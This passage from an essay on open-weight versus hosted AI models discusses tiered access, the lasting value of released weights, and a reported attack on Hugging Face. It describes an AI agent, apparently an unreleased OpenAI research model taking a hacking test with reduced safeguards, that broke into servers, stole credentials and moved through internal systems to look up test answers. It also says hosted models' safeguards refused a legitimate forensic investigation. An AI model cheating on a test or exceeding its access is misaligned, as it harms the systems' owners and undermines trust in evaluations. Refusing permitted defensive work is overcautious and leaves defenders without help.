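Reddel later co-wrote *Beyond the Binary* for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper is more favourable to openness than the thesis, and recommends giving people as much access to a model as its demonstrated safety justifies. Anyone could still download most models. Researchers with checked credentials could get the weights of more dangerous ones, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with these models in a sandbox, a controlled environment that prevents them from taking a copy.

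This plan suits a developer that was open in the past because it doesn't require anyone to withdraw existing models, many of which would probably count as low-risk. It also leaves room for future models that may be too dangerous for any open tier, so restricted access would not always lead to release.

The middle tier is the weakest. Meta offered the first LLaMA in a similar way, and the weights leaked. Fewer recipients and stricter checks might have prevented the leak, but they would also have excluded more people who could use the model well. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights stay with the developer.

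Tiers also work poorly if only one developer adopts them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases a similar one after minimal testing. In the example with yearly rates, if one laboratory acts alone, its rivals still release at a rate of 0.8 a year. Common standards would reduce that rate and give each developer more time to test its own models.

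### Benefits that also last

A developer can't take a released model away from attackers or anyone else. This helps scientists, who can't repeat an experiment if a company has retired the hosted model they used. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Those researchers can continue that work whatever DeepSeek publishes next.

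The US government values this permanence too. According to Commey, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or substantially changing the systems the agencies depend on. Yet the government also wanted the power to cut off other people's access. That same month, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5.

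An attack on Hugging Face the next month showed how a lasting copy can help a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran commands on one of the company's servers. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Fortune (2026) called the attack one of the first real ones of its kind.

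Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands.

The company then ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers. It finished the analysis in hours and says this would normally take days. None of the stolen credentials or attack data had to leave its systems, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had done the analysis.

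This is good evidence that hosted access can fail a legitimate user at a bad moment. It also weakens an assumption behind the early judgement of Kapoor and colleagues, who expected defenders to keep better access to the best tools than attackers would. But it is one case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models. Nobody tested how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM 5.2.

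OpenAI's own models, not an open-weight model, carried out the attack, breaking in to look up the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that was taking the test with reduced safeguards. Keeping that model's weights private did not prevent the attack, because the danger came from how OpenAI was using it.

Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Commey suggests two alternatives that don't require public weights. A provider could license a private copy to organisations such as hospitals and power companies, or verify investigators in advance and relax its safeguards for them during an emergency. Both would help only those who had arranged access beforehand, whereas anyone with suitable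 computers could download GLM 5.2 on the day of an attack.

If Z.ai had stopped releasing its models a week before the attack, Hugging Face could still have used GLM 5.2. It would have had a harder time in a later attack that only a newer, unreleased model could analyse.
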